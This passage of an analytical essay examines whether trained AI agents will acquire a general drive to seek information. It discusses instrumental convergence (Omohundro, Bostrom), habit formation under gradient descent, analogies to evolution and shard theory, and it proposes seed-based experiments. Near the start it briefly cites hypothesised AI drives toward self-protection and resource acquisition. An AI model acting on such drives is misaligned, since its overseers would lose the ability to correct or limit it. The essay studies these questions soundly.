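The planning argument is part of a broader argument about what advanced AI systems will do. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. The drives listed in his abstract include self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources. A general drive to explore isn't among them, although systems' drive to model their own operation comes close.

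In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Making better decisions is one such intermediate goal, so agents will tend to value many kinds of information. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the agent's best decision.

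Suppose the visitor from the restaurant example has one evening left and can read a perfectly reliable review of the new place. Without the review, her best choice is her favourite, worth 5 points. With it, she goes to the new place if it is worth 8 and to her favourite otherwise. That averages 6.5 points, so the review is worth 1.5. If her favourite were worth 9, the review would be worth nothing, because she would go to her favourite either way.

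So if the planning argument is right, agents will seek information only where it helps them achieve their goals. Bostrom says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

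Planning could still produce a lot of information seeking. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep checking that there are 32. If success is worth 1,000 points, the chance of a miscount is 1% and each check catches 90% of errors, the first check adds about 9 points in expectation, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. With a 1-point penalty per check, the agent should stop after the first, but it has no reason to stop if there is no penalty and it has nothing better to do.

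None of this requires the agent to value knowledge for its own sake. Some of the people most worried about what AI systems will pursue don't expect curiosity to be inevitable. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that AIs would inevitably value novelty.

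The habit argument doesn't depend on planning. Suppose an agent trains on many tasks in which it can look something up before it acts. Looking subtracts 1 point from its score, and in 80% of the tasks it also adds 5. An agent that always looks gains 3 points per task on average, and one that looks only when it helps gains 3.2. Training therefore strongly rewards looking but only weakly rewards learning when not to. If looking helped in only 20% of the tasks, always looking would gain nothing on average, while looking selectively would gain 0.8 points.

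Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights, its internal numbers, in whatever direction improves its score. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the same website, describes the result as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer". An agent that always looks before it acts would be an answer of this kind. Unlike a perfect planner, it would look even when the information was useless.

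The weak correlations between how much people explore in different tasks matter much more for the habit argument than for the planning argument. If people planned perfectly, cared only about reward and had the same to lose by exploring, they would all explore as much as each task warranted, and there would be no differences between people to correlate. A learned habit should vary in strength, because people have different histories. If the habit were general, people with a strong one should explore more than others in every task. The weak correlations suggest that habits of exploring are largely task-specific, or that any general habit is about equally strong in everyone.

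### Two opposite inferences

A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. Evolution shaped minds to deal with varied problems.
2. Those minds show no strong general exploration trait.
3. Trained agents resemble them in the relevant way.
4. Therefore, we shouldn't expect a general drive to explore in trained agents.

The evidence for step 2 is fairly good, although Jach and colleagues found a common dimension in how people explore. But the argument moves from a trait in step 2 to a drive in its conclusion, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true.

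The sceptic could repair the argument by concluding only that agents will show no strong exploration *trait*. That would follow, but it matters less in practice, because a company that releases one model to millions of people mainly needs to know how much that model explores, not whether it explores more than a rival model. The sceptic could instead change step 2 to say that people and animals have no general *drive*. The evidence for this is mixed. Most people chose to reveal the more uncertain of two prizes, but Witte and colleagues' participants avoided uncertain machines in the restless bandit.

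Someone who expects a drive could start from the same minds and argue in the other direction:

1. Nearly all animals seek information in many settings.
2. They do so because seeking it paid off across varied problems.
3. Training agents on varied problems will reward it in the same way.
4. Therefore, broadly trained agents will have a general drive to explore.

This argument at least concerns a drive in both its premise and its conclusion, but the animal studies don't establish step 1. Most of them measure how much an animal moves or how long it hesitates, and few offer information separately from food or safety. The horizon task came closer, but the rats preferred the unknown feeder only slightly.

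Step 2 could also fail if animals have separate tendencies to look for food, watch for predators and inspect possible mates, which together would look like one general drive. An agent with a similar collection of habits would explore in all its training tasks but might not seek information in a new one.

### How far training resembles evolution

Both arguments also need trained agents to resemble evolved minds in the relevant way. The table compares them on five points.

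| | Animals | Trained agents | Effect on a general drive in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Varied, but similar for most members of a species | Whatever developers choose | Helps only if agents can choose what to find out |
| Cost of exploring | Energy, time and danger | Often just a few extra steps | Makes one more likely |
| Shared parameters | Brain regions partly specialise | Tasks largely use the same weights | Makes one more likely |
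| Learning within a lifetime | Continues for life | Weights usually stay fixed after training | Makes an old habit harder to lose |
| What earns reward | Built-in rewards such as food, which evolution tied to survival | Scores that developers choose | Could go either way |

A language model first learns to predict a very wide range of text, but this training can't reward it for seeking information, because the model doesn't choose what it reads. Only later training, on tasks where the model acts and sees the results, can do that. This may be one reason why ordinary language models explored so little in bandit tasks.

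Risk is probably the largest difference. An animal that investigates a predator may be killed, so it makes sense that evolution combined interest in new things with fear of them. An agent that opens the wrong file in training gets a lower score at worst, and then starts the next task. Developers can penalise exploration, though. The scoring of ARC-AGI-3, for example, penalises every unnecessary action.

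An agent that uses the same weights for different tasks could carry a habit from one task to another. A change to the weights that makes it read a program before editing it might also make it check a customer's records before replying. However, a large network has enough capacity to learn a separate habit for each kind of task.

Evolution can also make novelty rewarding, so that an animal enjoys exploring even when it learns nothing useful. An agent gets such a reward only if its developers supply one, as Yang and Chen did by adding a curiosity signal to training. Most developers want agents to finish tasks, and reward them for that.

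### The dispute over the evolution analogy

AI researchers disagree about whether evolution is a useful guide to AI training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticises using human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI abilities. Pope argues that animals learn quickly during their lives, but most of what they learn disappears when they die, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. On his account, human abilities leapt ahead when culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned.

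Pope concluded that the human leap is no evidence about AI, because developers don't train AI systems by running billions of learning steps and then deleting the results. He considers learning within a human lifetime a much better comparison. On his account, each person in the modern world learned from scratch in that environment, rather than being an ancient mind moved into it.

Buckman takes the opposite view in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He points out that a network has separate phases of training and use, which people don't, and that a broadly capable network needs an internet's worth of text. If he is right, a network's weights are more like inherited instincts, and what it picks up during a single task is more like what an animal learns in its lifetime. Animals' instincts to seek information would then be a relevant precedent.

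In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but says that the differences don't affect his conclusions. He says evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. That is a reason to study evolution, but it doesn't make evolution informative about every question. How well the evidence on exploration carries over depends on whether agents and animals have similar reasons to seek information.

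Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that the preferences of trained AIs will be hard to predict, just as it would have been hard to predict from human evolution that people would enjoy ice cream. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, replies that the two offer no theory that data could refute. The ice cream example is still a useful warning, because an agent that often opened files in training might end up attached to opening files, whether or not they contained anything new.

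Pope's conclusion seems too strong if extended from sudden leaps in ability to exploration. He identifies a mechanism that AI training lacks, but animals may instead seek information because looking first helps in many kinds of task, and that reason applies to agents too. If biologists had found that animals never investigated anything unless they were hungry, we would have somewhat less reason to expect curious agents. Pope himself thinks AI progress could speed up if AIs deliberately sought out training data that gave them useful abilities, which is what the planning argument would predict.

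The dispute matters less for the human correlations than one might expect, because an adult's habits of exploring come from both genes and decades of rewards, and a correlation between two tasks can't separate the two. If lifetime learning is the better comparison, the human data are still relevant, but they describe people who learned in different families, schools and jobs, and copies of a model don't differ in this way.

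### Values that belong to particular situations

If lifetime learning is the right comparison, it matters how widely a learned habit spreads. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner addressed this in 2022 with shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre CHAI, describes human values as influences on decisions, called "shards", that form through rewards and become active in particular contexts. For example, when a friend's smile feels rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

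A review of whether shard theory is true for humans, also called *Shard Theory*, retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the juice pouch, to move around to find it and to work out where it might be. The review adds that the same might apply to AI, because developers often train AI with reinforcement learning too. Working out where the juice might be involves seeking information, but only about juice. A child could search persistently for juice and be incurious about everything else, and a population of such children would show weak correlations in exploration between tasks.

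Shard theory allows habits to broaden. The overview *Shard Theory* describes a baby who reaches for a bright red lollipop when she sees one. If crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the linked behaviours come to respond to a wider range of situations. A habit of looking could spread in the same way. If a child opens unfamiliar drawers and finds sweets, toys and crayons, each find strengthens the habit of opening drawers.

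Because the theory is compatible with both narrow and broad habits, weak correlations do little to confirm it. It would be easier to test if it predicted when a habit will spread. Researchers could train two groups of networks on the same tasks. In one group, the same button would reveal information in every task, and in the other, each task would have its own button. Both groups would then get a new task with a button they already knew. If habits spread through shared cues, the group trained with the common button should press it more often than the other group presses its button. Agents that planned would press about equally often in both groups once they understood what the buttons did.

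Genes complicate the comparison between people and trained agents. Pope and Turner deny that human values are a complicated set of genetically hard-coded drives, but exploration of a novel environment was partly heritable in a wild, cooperatively breeding species. Both could be true if genes affect exploration indirectly, for example by setting how rewarding novelty feels. In an agent, developers would choose how strongly novelty is rewarded.

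### What could stand in for individual differences

A trait requires individuals who differ, but all copies of a trained model have the same weights. Any differences in how they explore come from their instructions, what they have seen so far, or chance. If the copies have the same instructions and have seen the same things, the expected correlation between their exploration scores on two tasks is zero, however strongly the model explores. If they also respond without any randomness, their scores on each task are identical and the correlation is undefined.

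Researchers therefore need something else to treat as individuals. They could train the same network from many seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Networks from different seeds are a little like identical twins raised in the same home.

Checkpoints, which are versions of a network saved at successive stages of training, are more like one child at different ages. Correlations across them can mislead, because a network's exploration in two tasks may increase together even if it learns them separately, just as a child's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age. Checkpoints are better for studying when a habit appears. If a network starts to look before acting at about the same stage in every task, the tasks probably share a mechanism. Very different starting stages make separate mechanisms more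 likely.

Model families differ in data, size and training method, so comparing them is more like comparing species than individuals. Models from different families vary more than training runs that differ only in random seed, but there are few independent families, and their members also differ in ability.

Testing for a drive also requires deciding what counts as a population. If networks trained from 100 different seeds all seek information, that training method reliably produces the tendency, but another method might not. A claim about trained agents in general would need evidence from several training methods, with many seeds for each.

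### A test with useful and useless information

A better test would give many agents several different tasks that they didn't see in training, such as a set of slot machines, a maze and a search through documents. Each task would have a version in which information is useful and one in which it is useless. Before each decision, an agent could give up some reward to inspect something. In the useful version, it could inspect a machine it can play, a wing of the maze it can enter or a document about its question. In the useless version, the machine would be locked, the wing closed or the document about a different question.

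Researchers can vary how many points an agent loses by looking and find the maximum it will give up for a look. They could set up the useful versions so that a look is worth 10 points to an agent that only maximizes points, and the useless versions so that a look is worth nothing. The maximum is negative if the agent looks only when it receives points for doing so.

The table uses invented numbers to show what two typical agents might pay for information under each of four explanations. Each cell lists the price for useful information first, then the price for useless information.

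| Explanation | Agent | Slot machines | Maze | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive without a trait | A | 16 / 6 | 15 / 5 | 17 / 7 |
| | B | 15 / 5 | 17 / 7 | 16 / 6 |
| Trait without a drive | A | 14 / 4 | 13 / 3 | 14 / 4 |
| | B | 6 / −4 | 7 / −3 | 6 / −4 |
| Task-specific strategies | A | 16 / 6 | 4 / −6 | 10 / 0 |
| | B | 15 / 5 | 5 / −5 | 10 / 0 |
| General ability | A | 10 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 10 / 0 |
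| | B | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 |

If the agents have a drive but no trait, both pay more than information is worth in every task, and neither consistently pays more than the other. If they have a trait but no drive, A always pays more than B, but their average payment equals what the information is worth. If their strategies are task-specific, both pay too much to look at slot machines and too little to look around the maze. Real agents could combine these patterns. For example, if A paid 18 and 8 in every task and B paid 12 and 2, they would show both a drive and a trait.

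General ability is the easiest explanation to overlook. The able agent A gives up about as much for a look as the look is worth, while B gives up nearly the same amount whether or not it can use the information. If researchers tested only the versions where the information is useless, B would seem more curious than A in every task, and they would report its lack of understanding as a trait. They can tell the two apart by measuring how much more each agent gives up for useful information than for useless information. This difference should also correlate with scores on tasks with nothing to find out, such as arithmetic.

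The planning argument predicts that nearly all the agents would score like the able agent A. If the agents were clearly willing to pay for useless information in new tasks, that would support the habit argument, provided that they passed two checks. First, they would have to understand that the information was useless, which researchers could test by seeing whether they ever tried to play a locked machine. Second, they would have to pay less for a look they knew would show a blank screen. An agent that paid just as much for the blank screen would have a habit of pressing a button rather than of seeking information.

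About 85 seeds would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Testing for a general drive would take fewer, because the test is whether nearly every agent gives up reward for information in every task. Networks trained from different seeds may differ only slightly, but researchers can measure small differences by resetting each network and testing it many times, which they can't do with a person. Suppose the amount of reward agents will give up has a variance of 0.01 between seeds, and an estimate of it from a single game has a variance of 25. Averaging ten thousand games per agent would still give a reliability of 0.8. That many games is practical for a small network, but results from small networks may not hold for large language models, which developers can rarely afford to train many times.

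The same experiment could test the two inferences from evolved minds by varying the training. Some groups of networks would train on two tasks, others on ten or fifty, and looking would reduce reward for some groups but not for others. If broad training creates a general habit, agents that trained on more tasks should give up more reward for useless information in new tasks, especially if looking had not reduced their reward in training. If agents in every group gave up almost no reward for useless information, the habit argument would fail for this kind of network, even if the agents sought useful information in every task.
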